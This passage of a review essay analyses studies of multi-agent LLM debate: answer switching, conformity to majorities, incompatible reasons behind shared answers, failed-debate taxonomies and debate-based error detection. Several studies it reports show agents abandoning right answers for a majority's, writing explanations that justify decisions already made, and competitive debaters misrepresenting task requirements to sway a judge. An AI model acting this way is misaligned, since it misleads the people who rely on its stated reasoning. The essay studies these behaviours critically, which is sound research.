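Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether larger groups stay more independent, using up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. They mainly measured how varied the agents' answers were, rather than how correlated their errors were. On hard exam questions, the variety in debating groups levelled off at that of about 1.2 independent agents. The copies agreed almost completely before they debated, so debate had little variety to remove. On hard maths problems, though, debate reduced the variety among thirty agents from that of about six independent agents to that of 1.8.

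However, much of the variety among the agents working alone came from different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether each answer was right, extra agents soon stopped adding independent evidence, with or without debate. Of the changes they tested, only mixing different models raised the limit on how much independent evidence a group could provide.

### Decisions before explanations

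Batra and colleagues tested when agents switch answers. Suppose an agent has answered B, reads two replies in favour of C, writes several paragraphs and switches to C. The researchers returned to the point where the agent had read the replies but not yet written anything, added the words that introduce a final answer, and checked which option the model gave the highest probability. If it was already C, the paragraphs the agent wrote afterwards could not explain the switch.

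| Changed answers already in place before the agent wrote any reasoning, in % | After reading the others | In reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

An interrupted agent usually repeats its previous answer. Agents that kept their answer throughout gave that same answer 97% to 99% of the time when interrupted. This tendency is why the figures for reflection are so much lower. It also means that 48.5% is not equivalent to a coin toss, even though many of the questions have only two options.

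Batra and colleagues also replaced Qwen's reasoning with other text to test whether its content mattered. Repeating "Let me work through this carefully." in its place left the gap between debate and reflection about the same. Substituting reasoning about a different question cut the gap from 43.0 points to 4.6. Most of that change came from reflection, where the share rose from about 22% to 48%. Perhaps the irrelevant reasoning made the agent less likely to repeat its old answer, and on a question with two options, dropping the old answer means choosing the new one.

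The test needs a list of options, so it left out questions with numerical answers, where an agent has the most to gain from working through the problem itself. Between a third and a half of the changed answers were not yet in place when the agent began writing, so writing still mattered in many cases.

Another experiment separated the influence of a peer's answer from that of its reasoning by measuring how much each raised the odds of the peer's answer relative to the agent's own. With Qwen, seeing only the peer's final answer multiplied these odds by about 1.8, seeing only the reasoning by 3.7, and seeing the full message by 7.0. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence of the two parts with Qwen and 60% with Gemma. These percentages may be too high, because the researchers removed only the line with the final answer, and the reasoning above it could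 still reveal the answer. Zhao and colleagues removed every mention of an answer and also found that reasoning mattered.

Reasoning can have this much influence even if agents decide before they reason, because the influential reasoning is what an agent reads from its peers. A peer's argument can change the agent's most probable answer before the agent starts writing. The agent's own explanation often comes too late to affect the choice and may instead justify it. This may have happened in the 2023 experiment, when an agent switched to the right answer, 4, but blamed the error on the solution that had given 4 all along.

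Three agreeing explanations in a debate transcript are weaker evidence than they appear. An agent may have adopted another agent's conclusion and then written new arguments for it, which look like a separate check.

The agents also gave the same text different weight depending on who had supposedly written it. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's reply as the agent's own earlier reply, the odds shifted in that reply's favour by a factor of 2.1 with Qwen and 3.7 with Gemma. Moving the reply elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

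Invented descriptions of the peer mattered too. Calling it a professor rather than a member of the public made little difference to Qwen or Llama but doubled the odds with Gemma. Changing its stated track record from poor to strong raised the odds by a factor of 1.7 to 6.7, depending on the model. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description. Putting track record ahead of title is sensible, but it helps only if the stated record is true.

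### Saying "I agree" about matters of opinion

Agents can also express agreement or disagreement without changing their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports debates on 50 survey questions about political and social issues, with no right answers. The debates used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling, which are stronger models than those in most debate studies. Some groups used a single model, some combined versions of GPT-5.6, and some combined models from different developers.

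Qian examined the same debates in five ways, which he calls layers:

- Layer A records how far each agent says it agrees with the message it is answering.
- Layer B has an outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge whether the text of the reply matches that label.
- Layer C counts how often an agent changes its own answer after a message.
- Layer D uses the open models' probabilities to measure how firmly they hold their positions.
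- Layer E compares each agent's last answer with its first.

In some turns the prompt told the agent to look for common ground, and in others to stress-test every position. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies with the common-ground prompt and in 10% to 19% with the stress-test prompt. Gemini, judging the wording of the replies, chose the same label as the agent in 82% to 92% of cases, so the stress-test prompt produced real objections in the text. Even then, most objections were qualified, and only 9 of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement.

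Agents switched options after only 4% to 5% of messages, and 92.2% to 96.6% of their final choices matched their initial ones. When Qian secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's conclusion, the other agent reported disagreement in 76% of its replies instead of 26%, but changed its answer only slightly more often (7.7% against 6.4%).

Objections lowered Qwen3.8-27B's ratings of its own reasons. After two consecutive replies that disagreed, it rated its earlier statement 5.8 out of 7, compared with 6.7 when neutral filler replaced the other agent's argument. Inkling's ratings barely changed. Each model's confidence in the option it had chosen stayed near certainty.

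Agents did switch when they conceded a point. In one debate, the question was whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. A GPT-5.6 agent first chose "not a moral issue", arguing that an orientation is not something to approve or condemn. Inkling replied that people ordinarily understand the question to be about relationships and would read that answer as an evasion. The GPT-5.6 agent accepted this point, which its own reasoning had missed, and changed to "morally acceptable". Qian argues that agents rarely gain new information this way because they all work from the same prompt and much the same knowledge. He recommends giving them different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree.

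These stable opinions seem to contradict the rapid convergence in the debates of Batra and colleagues. Qian suggests that debates on factual questions converge because agents can test an argument against the facts and side with whoever is right, or at least with whoever sounds most confident. Opinion questions have no correct answer to converge on.

That can only be part of the explanation. With Qwen3.5-9B, debate increased unanimity more on questions without a right answer (37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy) than on exam-style reasoning (20 points).

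The two studies also counted different things, which probably matters more. The 94% to 99% unanimity figure covers only questions on which the agents first disagreed. Qian's figures cover all his questions, and with no instruction about tone, his agents already agreed strongly with 65% to 92% of the messages they received. An agent whose partner has chosen the same option has no different answer to switch to. Many of his debates also had only two agents, so neither faced a majority.

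The secret opposition was a harder test because the partner argued for the other side. But the agents could still see each other's initial answers, and an agent that suddenly attacks an answer they had both given may not be very persuasive. The models also differed in size and in how much they reasoned before replying. Giving both sets of models the same questions, with the same initial disagreements, would show how much each difference contributes.

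An agent's statement that it agrees is weak evidence. In Qian's debates, whether agents said they agreed depended heavily on the prompt, so a developer who measures consensus by asking them may only be measuring the effect of the instructions' tone.

### One answer, incompatible reasons

In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang describe three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that the drug stimulates the heart's adrenaline receptors, another that it blocks a receptor that slows the heart, and the third that it stops the breakdown of acetylcholine. Only the second explanation is correct, and the third mechanism would slow the heart further. A vote would count three correct answers, but a doctor who relied on a wrong explanation could make a serious mistake with the next patient.

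To look for such cases, Wang and Yang split each reply into steps and compared the steps of agents that had chosen the same answer. One program scored how similar two steps were in meaning, and another flagged contradictions. The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 72B, an older open model, on 499 medical questions with three to ten options. In the "grounded" debate, agents had to name a medical fact to support each claim and say whether they agreed with the others' claims.

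| | Independent agents | Ordinary debate | Grounded debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of reasoning (maximum 1) | 0.801 | 0.769 | 0.914 |
| Steps flagged as contradictory | 16.1% | 5.4% | 12.7% |
| Experts' key points covered | 88.8% | 80.2% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |

After an ordinary debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but they also shared less reasoning and omitted more of the points that medical experts considered necessary. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. They think agents under pressure to revise delete conflicting statements without replacing them with shared ones.

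Shorter replies might produce the same pattern. The prompt for the first answer included the instruction "Think step by step", while the debate prompt only had instructions to use the other replies and give an answer. Some agents then wrote no reasoning. An agent that writes less has fewer chances to contradict anyone and will also cover fewer of the experts' points. Repeating "Think step by step" in the debate prompt would help separate the effect of shorter replies from the effect of the debate.

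The fall in contradictions is also uncertain because the comparison leaves out the 14% of questions on which no two agents gave the same answer after the debate. If Wang and Yang assume the worst about those questions, contradictions increase. On a second test of 500 exam questions with four options, the share without a majority rose from 0.4% before the debate to 15.2% after it. Other studies find the opposite. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 84.2%, because if the questions without a majority counted as wrong, the group must have been right on 421 of the other 424. Unreadable answers may be part of the explanation.

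Cases as stark as the atropine example are probably uncommon. Three medically trained raters compared 50 pairs of agents that had given the same answer. They gave even the one-third of pairs with the lowest automatic scores an average of 4.0 out of 5, meaning the same core reasoning and key facts. The automatic score is a crude measure. Pairs that chose different answers scored between 0.83 and 0.95, about the same as pairs that agreed, probably because the agents used the same medical vocabulary.

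The grounded debate made the agents' reasoning much more alike but not more accurate. Its accuracy was 2.4 points below that of independent agents, a difference that could be due to chance. It did make mistakes easier to see. In one case, a patient was in shock after heavy bleeding, and two of the three agents stated that his blood vessels' resistance to flow would fall, when it rises. Both corrected themselves later in the same reply and chose the right treatment, so a count of final answers would have shown only their agreement.

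## How debates that end in a wrong answer go wrong

When a debate ends in a wrong answer, some agents may have been right earlier, so three studies from 2026 examined the individual rounds. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna) tracked how ten copies of a small model changed their answers. *M3MAD-Bench* sorted 100 failed debates by hand. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues) used language models to label the errors in 3,211 failed debates. In most failed debates, no agent seems to have had the right answer to begin with, but groups of small models also lose many right answers that they had.

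### Right agents that change their answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, all far weaker than current frontier models, on GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in grade-school maths problems with large, unusual ones. MMLU-Hard has exam questions on physics, maths, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 of the GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. Each agent answered and then revised twice, after reading shortened versions of the other nine agents' reasoning.

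Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two controls, reflection and a condition in which agents revised after reading nine pieces of reasoning about unrelated questions.

The table gives four measures besides accuracy. The harmful flip rate is the share of agents with a right answer that switch to a wrong one in the next round, and the corrective flip rate is the share with a wrong answer that switch to the right one. Majority match is the share of agents whose answer matches the most common answer among the other agents in the previous round. The oracle gap is the difference between how often at least one agent is right and how often the vote is right.

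| In % (oracle gap in points) | Accuracy after reflection | Accuracy after debate | Harmful flips | Corrective flips | Majority match | Oracle gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 61.0 | 58.8 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73.4 | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 41.0 | 39.3 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 58.4 | 9.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 48.3 | 20.7 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 66.7 | 60.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 | 85.5 | 13.7 |
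| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 47.7 | 45.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 | 70.2 | 24.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 65.3 | 62.0 | 14.8 | 17.7 | 80.5 | 19.0 |

Debate did worse than reflection in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

Bertalanič and Fortuna call the majority match "modal sycophancy" and describe it as agents abandoning their own reasoning to adopt the majority's answer. But their appendix defines the measure as the share of all agents that match the majority, whether or not they changed their answer, so the highest figure, 85.5%, is not the share that gave in. On the same questions, 87.2% of Qwen's first answers already matched the team's most common one, so agents that never changed their answers would have scored about as high. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, the match reached 97.4% in a round where only 2.2% of the agents changed their answer.

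Harmful flips are better evidence that agents gave up right answers. Ministral's 70.0% rate on GSM-Hard is for the last round, when few agents were still right. The flip rates and the individual agents' final accuracy of 14.4% imply that about 19 of every 100 agents were right before that round. About 13 of those changed to a wrong answer, and about 9 of the other 81 changed to the right one.

Social pressure is a poor explanation for this case. Ministral's agents matched the majority only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed with each other less after debate than after reflection. Reading about unrelated problems also hurt their accuracy, which was 31.3% compared with 48.3% after reflection. Long prompts seem to have disrupted Ministral's calculations regardless of content, though the other agents' solutions lowered accuracy more than the unrelated text did.

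The length limit also hurt Ministral's results on MMLU-Hard. In a first run with at most 350 tokens per reply, 82.2% of its replies in the last round of debate had no readable answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut debate's deficit against reflection from 26.3 points to 3.3, and the table uses the results with the higher limit. On GSM-Hard the limit stayed at 350, but almost all the replies had a readable answer.

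In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that agents often switched from right to wrong answers after reading each other's reasoning. They formed ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and each team took three 100-question tests five times. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of revision. Accuracy fell after the revisions in 21 of the 30 pairings of team and test, including all ten on CommonsenseQA.

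A weak member can hurt a team even when stronger agents outnumber it. Two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost 8.0 points on CommonsenseQA, 8.2 on MMLU and 6.8 on GSM8K. However, three Llama agents also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points, so Mistral can't have caused the whole decline. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, changed by less than a point on each test. The small reasoning model in the later study was similarly stable. On MMLU-Hard, debate raised its accuracy to 90.0%, compared with 87.0% after reflection, a difference of only three questions.

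### Better agents and worse votes

With Qwen, corrective flips were more frequent than harmful ones on both tests, yet the group did worse than after reflection. This can happen when the corrections come on questions that the group would have answered correctly anyway. For example, suppose ten agents debate two questions, and six start out right on each. On the first question, all ten end up right. On the second, two of the six switch to the wrong answer that the other four share. There are four corrective flips and two harmful ones, and the agents' average accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the vote was right on both questions before the debate and is right on only the first afterwards.

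In three of the six combinations of model and test, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after reflection, but the vote was less accurate.

| Accuracy in % | Average agent, reflection | Average agent, debate | Vote, reflection | Vote, debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 54.0 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 32.2 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 42.4 | 43.8 | 47.7 | 45.0 |

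For Qwen, voting added 7.0 points to the average agent's accuracy after reflection but only 2.7 after debate. It would be fairer to blame the agents' loss of independence than the vote, which Bertalanič and Fortuna say cancelled out the agents' gains.

### Right answers that the group does not select

For Ministral on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer at the end of the debate on 53.0% of the problems, but the group's vote was right on only 20.7%. This oracle gap of 32.3 points suggests that a better way of choosing among the answers could greatly improve the group's accuracy.

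The oracle gap overstates what better selection could achieve, especially on multiple-choice questions. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, but a vote over their guesses would be right 25% of the time, which leaves an oracle gap of 69 points.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure for pairs of models that had to decide whether a reply contained an error. Always choosing whichever model was right would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's mistakes. But when two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be right, so this range shows how often the models made different mistakes, not whether anyone could tell which was right.

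A large oracle gap, the difference between how often at least one agent is right and how often the vote is right, does not show that debate did harm. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after reflection than after debate for all three models (for Llama, 41.7 points compared with 24.3). Debate narrowed the gap partly by eliminating right answers. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, at least one agent was right on 59.9% of the problems after debate and the vote was right on 58.6%, a gap of only 1.3 points. After reflection, the figures were 70.0% and 63.0%, so the gap was larger even though the vote was right more often.

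In *M3MAD-Bench*, 17 of the 100 failed debates were selection failures, in which a right answer appeared during the debate but did not become the final one. The 2023 debate about a toy factory is an example, because one agent gave the right answer, 18, in the second round and changed it in the third. A vote over the last answers could not select 18, because both agents ended on the same wrong answer. A procedure that also looked at earlier rounds could have found the 18, but it would have needed a reason to prefer it to the agents' final answer.

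### Mistakes that no agent disputes

*M3MAD-Bench* classifies 65 of the 100 failed debates as "collective delusion", in which agents reinforce each other's wrong assumptions. This also happened in the 2023 debate about socks and dishes, where both agents made the same omission and kept agreeing.

In the remaining 18 cases, either an agent with the right answer gives in to a wrong consensus, or the debate deteriorates because agents repeat themselves or stop following the required format. The first problem can therefore explain at most 18% of these failures, although it is the one Wynn and colleagues emphasise.

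The sorting relies on human judgement, and the researchers do not report how many people did it or how often they agreed. The term "collective delusion" also implies that the discussion strengthened the error. But copies of one model often make the same mistake before any discussion, so the agents in some of these debates might have given the same wrong answer without it.

Data from Pitre and colleagues support the main finding that most failed debates start without a right answer. They ran 7,300 debates on tests of finance, medicine, ethics, coding and general knowledge. The teams had three, five or seven agents and used open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. On the six tests other than coding, 44.2% of the debates ended in a wrong answer. In 13.5% of all debates, the group overrode a minority that had been right at the start, and in 3.6% it abandoned a majority that had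 been right. These cases make up roughly 30% to 40% of the failures, depending on how much the two kinds overlap, so no agent was right at the start in the other 60% to 70%.

A correct minority prevailed in only 5.8% of the debates, and groups overrode correct minorities more than twice as often. With seven agents, correct minorities prevailed in 2.5% of debates and lost in 17.7%, partly because a larger team is more likely to include one agent that happens to be right.

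### Why longer debates are wrong more often

In the study by Pitre and colleagues, debates that ended after one round were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer debates. This gap alone doesn't show that discussion makes answers worse.

The debates stopped as soon as all the agents agreed, so in a one-round debate every agent gave the same answer before reading anyone else's. Pitre and colleagues point out that questions all the agents answer alike at the start are usually easy. The harder questions went on to further rounds.

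The same pattern would appear without any discussion. In the earlier example of three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. When the agents split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time (0.441 / 0.630). The difference is usually even larger if some questions are harder than others. So the number of rounds is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but we can't use it to determine whether the rounds did harm.

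A better test is to compare the first majority with the final answer on the same questions.

| % of debates | First majority wrong, final answer right | First majority right, final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA (finance) | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 24.9 | 4.8 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 56.2 | 0.4 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 16.3 | 1.8 |
| Ethics | 3.3 | 12.3 |
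| Overall | 20.7 | 3.6 |

By this measure, debate improved accuracy from 38.7% to 55.8%. It lowered accuracy only on the ethics questions, from 70.5% to 61.5%.

Much of the improvement probably came from agents that had not answered at first. In 46.3% of the debates, at least one agent replied "UNKNOWN" at some point. On MedQA, the first majority was right in only 7.2% of debates, which is far too low for multiple-choice questions unless many agents gave no usable answer. The study also has no reflection control, so a second attempt alone might have helped as much as reading the other agents' replies. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that longer debates are worse because of their length.

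### How well models can label the errors

To label errors in a transcript, Pitre and colleagues first had GPT-5.4-nano summarise it and list possible errors with supporting evidence. Models then matched these to a fixed set of labels. The researchers compared the results with labels agreed by human annotators for 200 failed debates. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 for six broad categories and 0.84 for specific errors. The researchers found that having models label a whole transcript in one step was too unreliable to use, especially for specific errors.

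The prompt for the step-by-step method assumed that the debate had failed, and explaining a known failure is easier than detecting one. With a different prompt that did not reveal the outcome, the model labelled at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that had ended with the right answer. Rejecting every debate with a labelled error would therefore reject about nine in ten of these right answers.

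Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful and failed debates differ mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group. "Premature consensus", in which agents agree before checking the answer, appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. But the model that labeled the debates was given the outcome only for the failed ones, which may have influenced what it labeled premature.

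Their own later experiment supports the same conclusion. For each of 152 questions, they chose one debate that ended in a right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer, and a model labelled all 304 without being shown the outcomes. It labelled 134 debates as having premature consensus, split almost evenly between those with right and wrong answers. This experiment used a slightly stricter definition of premature consensus, and matching the questions removed differences in difficulty. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that early agreement separates failed debates from successful ones.

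The same 304 debates were used to test whether an error can be predicted one round before it occurs. Given the discussion so far, GPT-4.1-mini predicted premature consensus with 46% precision and 46% recall, which is close to guessing because 44% of the debates contained the error. A simple statistical model did better, with 60% precision and 69% recall, though it used only the pattern of answers and stated confidence, not the arguments. But the labels it was predicting came from another model, and two labelling runs agreed on only 81% of the debates.

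### Token probabilities as a warning

Another possible warning is the probability that a model assigns to each token as it writes. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested whether low probabilities reveal weak arguments. One GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argued that a student's essay deserved a score in a particular range, and another, the Auditor, looked for flaws in that argument. GPT-5-mini then rated both agents' arguments and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or serious contradictions.

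Token probabilities are a less reliable warning for the Auditor, whose job is to find errors, than for the Constructor. Given one flagged and one unflagged argument picked at random, they identify the flagged one 63.4% of the time for the Auditor and 80.4% for the Constructor, where guessing would give 50%. Their average correlation with the ratings was also weaker for the Auditor (0.18, compared with 0.34).

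Even these figures are probably too high. Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities, such as averaging over the first or last part of a reply, and reported whichever worked best in each case. The ratings also came from another model, and the published results cover only essay scoring, where no answer key can show which argument was right. A fluent argument can also be false, and in 2022 weighting votes by the model's own probabilities barely improved self-consistency.

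### What a better vote could repair

Voting before the debate instead of after it would prevent some failures. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, reflection succeeded in 100 cases in which debate failed. In 56 of them, most of the ten agents were right before the debate, so a vote on their first answers would have produced the right answer. But always voting on the first answers would also discard the corrections agents make during debate. In the debates run by Pitre and colleagues, these corrections outnumbered the right answers that became wrong by almost six to one.

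When only a minority of agents is right, counting votes can't identify the right answer. The agents' stated confidence is nearly useless for this too, so someone has to check the competing solutions. In *The Cost of Consensus*, between 79% and 96% of the first confidence ratings, depending on the model, were the maximum of 100. In the debates of Pitre and colleagues, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the final answer was wrong and by 5.5 when it was right.

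If every agent makes the same mistake, no voting rule can recover the right answer, because no agent has proposed it. Adding more copies of the same model is unlikely to help detect the error. Pitre and colleagues found no significant reduction in failures when they increased teams from three agents to seven. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6% to 36.4%.

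Agents can talk each other out of a correct judgement even when they are given the right answer. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Three copies of Qwen3-4B that criticised each other's verdicts were right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to examine, so criticism can lead an agent that was right to adopt another's confident but wrong verdict.

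## Debates set up to find errors

A group of agents can make its answers slightly more accurate while missing half the errors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the group flags 15 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The agents then revise the flagged answers, which fixes 6 wrong ones and makes 4 right ones wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but the group found only 10 of the 20 errors, a recall of 50%. Of its 15 flags, 10 were correct, a precision of 67%.

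Very different panels can reach the same accuracy:

| Answers flagged | Errors among them | Fixed | Spoiled | Recall | Precision | Accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 82% |
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| 40 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 100% | 50% | 82% |

The first panel misses 18 of the 20 errors. The third finds all 20, but a person checking its flags has to read 40 answers.

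### Why few studies count the errors

Most benchmarks supply only the right final answer to each question. Checking a solution against that answer doesn't show which step went wrong, and it can miss errors because a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. To count the errors that agents find, someone first has to read the solutions and mark every faulty step.

Many debates also stop as soon as the agents agree. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, 24.3% of debates ended after the first round, before any agent had read another's answer. If the agents in these debates had all made the same mistake, they had no chance to detect it, so the transcripts can't show whether they would have.

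Open-ended tasks have no agreed list of errors from which to calculate recall, because experts may disagree about the weaknesses of an essay or a research plan. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting errors into correct texts, since they then know where each error is. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones people and models make naturally.

### Debaters that cooperate

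Chen and colleagues found that pairs of models often make different mistakes, and in October 2025 they proposed a debate that would use those differences to find errors. They tested it on RealMistake, a dataset of language model responses in which people have labelled the errors. It includes 140 responses by GPT-4 to each of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets certain requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question has an answer. About 62% of the responses contain an error. The debaters included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small and DeepSeek-R1, all well behind current frontier models.

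In this "collaborative" debate, two models first judge separately whether a response contains an error. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, each defends its verdict before a judge, which runs on the same model as the first debater. The debaters are prompted to seek the truth together. Each must propose two to four tests that could settle the question, apply them to both sides, acknowledge the other's strongest correct point and name a possible flaw in its own argument. A program checks whether the debaters' quotations appear word for word in the original text, and the judge sees the result.

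Chen and colleagues compared this method with two others. In competitive debate, the debaters defend opposite verdicts and each tries to persuade the judge. In consensus-seeking debate, which Chen's team adapted from Du and colleagues' 2023 method, the agents try to agree.

### How competing debaters mislead a judge

A competitive debater succeeds by persuading the judge, even if its verdict is wrong. Chen and colleagues found such debaters misrepresenting the task's requirements and making overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed". Consensus-seeking debaters often just repeated each other's arguments.

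Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a response contains an error, or odds of 3 to 2, and then reads an objection to the response. If debaters raise such objections twice as often when there is an error as when there isn't, the odds double to 3 to 1, or 75%. But a debater told to argue that there is an error will object either way, so the objection carries no information and the probability should stay at 60%. A real judge may still believe the objection and do worse than it would have without a debate.

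Economists call this situation "cheap talk" because the sender faces no penalty for any message and cares only about the receiver's decision. Chen and colleagues prove that competition is not guaranteed to improve on the judge's initial information, while collaboration can. The comparison favours collaboration, though, because the proof considers the worst outcome for the judge under competition and the best under collaboration. It also assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, whereas the experiments only used prompts that told them to. Competitive debate has helped judges in some other settings, which is consistent with the proof.

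Chen and colleagues measured detection mainly by the F2 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

The table gives averages over the three tasks and ten runs. The first model in each pair also supplied the judge.

| F2 in % | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
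| Llama and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama and Mistral | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Collaborative debate did best among the three kinds of debate, beating consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points. But GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with Mistral, a much weaker model.

Competitive debate did worst when GPT-4o-mini faced DeepSeek-R1. Judging by its scores in a single run on the task about answerable questions, the judge flagged only 20 of the 140 responses and found 10 of the 87 errors. Competitive debate did poorly partly because the debaters had to argue about every response. Even when both had initially reached the same verdict, one had to defend a verdict it had rejected. Competitive debate improved when Chen and colleagues let it skip those cases, but it still did worse than collaborative debate for every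 pair of models.

Extra computation does not explain the advantage of collaborative debate. At a matched budget of about 14,700 tokens per response, it scored higher than self-consistency with either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. A vote over samples from both models levelled off at about 82%, even with 28 model calls. Mixing models seems to be essential, because two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9% in a collaborative debate, below the 82.2% that one copy scored alone. The prompt's special features mattered much less. When Chen and colleagues removed the quotation checks, confidence ratings and self-criticism, the score fell by only 0.6 points, to about the level of consensus-seeking debate.

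### A high score for flagging everything

A program that flagged every response without reading it would have done better than any of these debates. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 62%, so its F2 score would be

5 × 0.62 × 1 / (4 × 0.62 + 1) = 0.89.

The best average F2 score for any debate on GPT-4's responses was 86.3%, in a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama. The human checkers' three F2 scores average only 89.4%. F2 is a reasonable choice when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, but when most responses in a dataset are wrong, it hardly penalises a detector that flags every response as wrong.

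The debates came close to that behaviour. The number of responses they flagged can be calculated from the reported F1 and F2 scores. On the maths problems, the debate with the best average found all 87 errors, but it flagged 135 of the 140 responses. It gained most over a single agent on the answerability task, where GPT-4o-mini alone found 68 of 87 errors with 39 false alarms and the debate found 78 with 42 false alarms. That is a real improvement, but the debate cleared only 20 responses, and 9 of those contained an error.

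A correct verdict of "error" also doesn't prove that the agents found the actual mistake. The scores for Llama and DeepSeek-R1 imply that their collaborative debate flagged 84 of the 87 faulty maths problems. But when Chen and colleagues checked the transcripts for the mistakes that human annotators had marked, they found them mentioned in 29% to 58% of cases, depending on the kind of mistake. For numbers in the wrong format, the figure was 44%, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-R1 alone. These percentages are rough because some kinds of mistake were rare, but they suggest that many of the correct verdicts rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

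### When criticism does more good than harm

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer gains in error detection. The study tested debate on 100 public data tables with inserted errors such as typos and missing values. One agent, the generator, lists the cells it judges to be wrong. Another, the critic, checks each entry against the data table and objects to any it finds unfounded. The generator then revises the list, for up to three rounds. All the agents in the results table below were copies of Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025.

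| | Precision in % | Recall in % | F1 in % | Tokens per table of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 27.9 | 17.2 | 19.1 | 4,539 |
| Vote over three samples | 29.1 | 14.9 | 17.8 | 7,485 |
| Vote over five samples | 26.8 | 15.8 | 17.6 | 12,519 |
| Debate | 68.5 | 44.1 | 46.5 | 28,558 |

Voting did not help, because the samples tended to miss the same wrong cells, and when only one flagged a wrong cell, the others outvoted it. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the five-sample vote, but five samples did no better than three, so a larger vote would probably not have matched debate. Debate still missed more than half of the errors.

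Other models gained less. F1 rose from 15.0% to 22.6% with Qwen3 235B and from 14.5% to 21.9% with DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to improve from 7.8% to 38.8%, but a single Gemini agent had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because the scoring program could not parse its replies. With stricter formatting instructions, the single agent reached 37.4%, which reduced debate's lead to 1.4 points.

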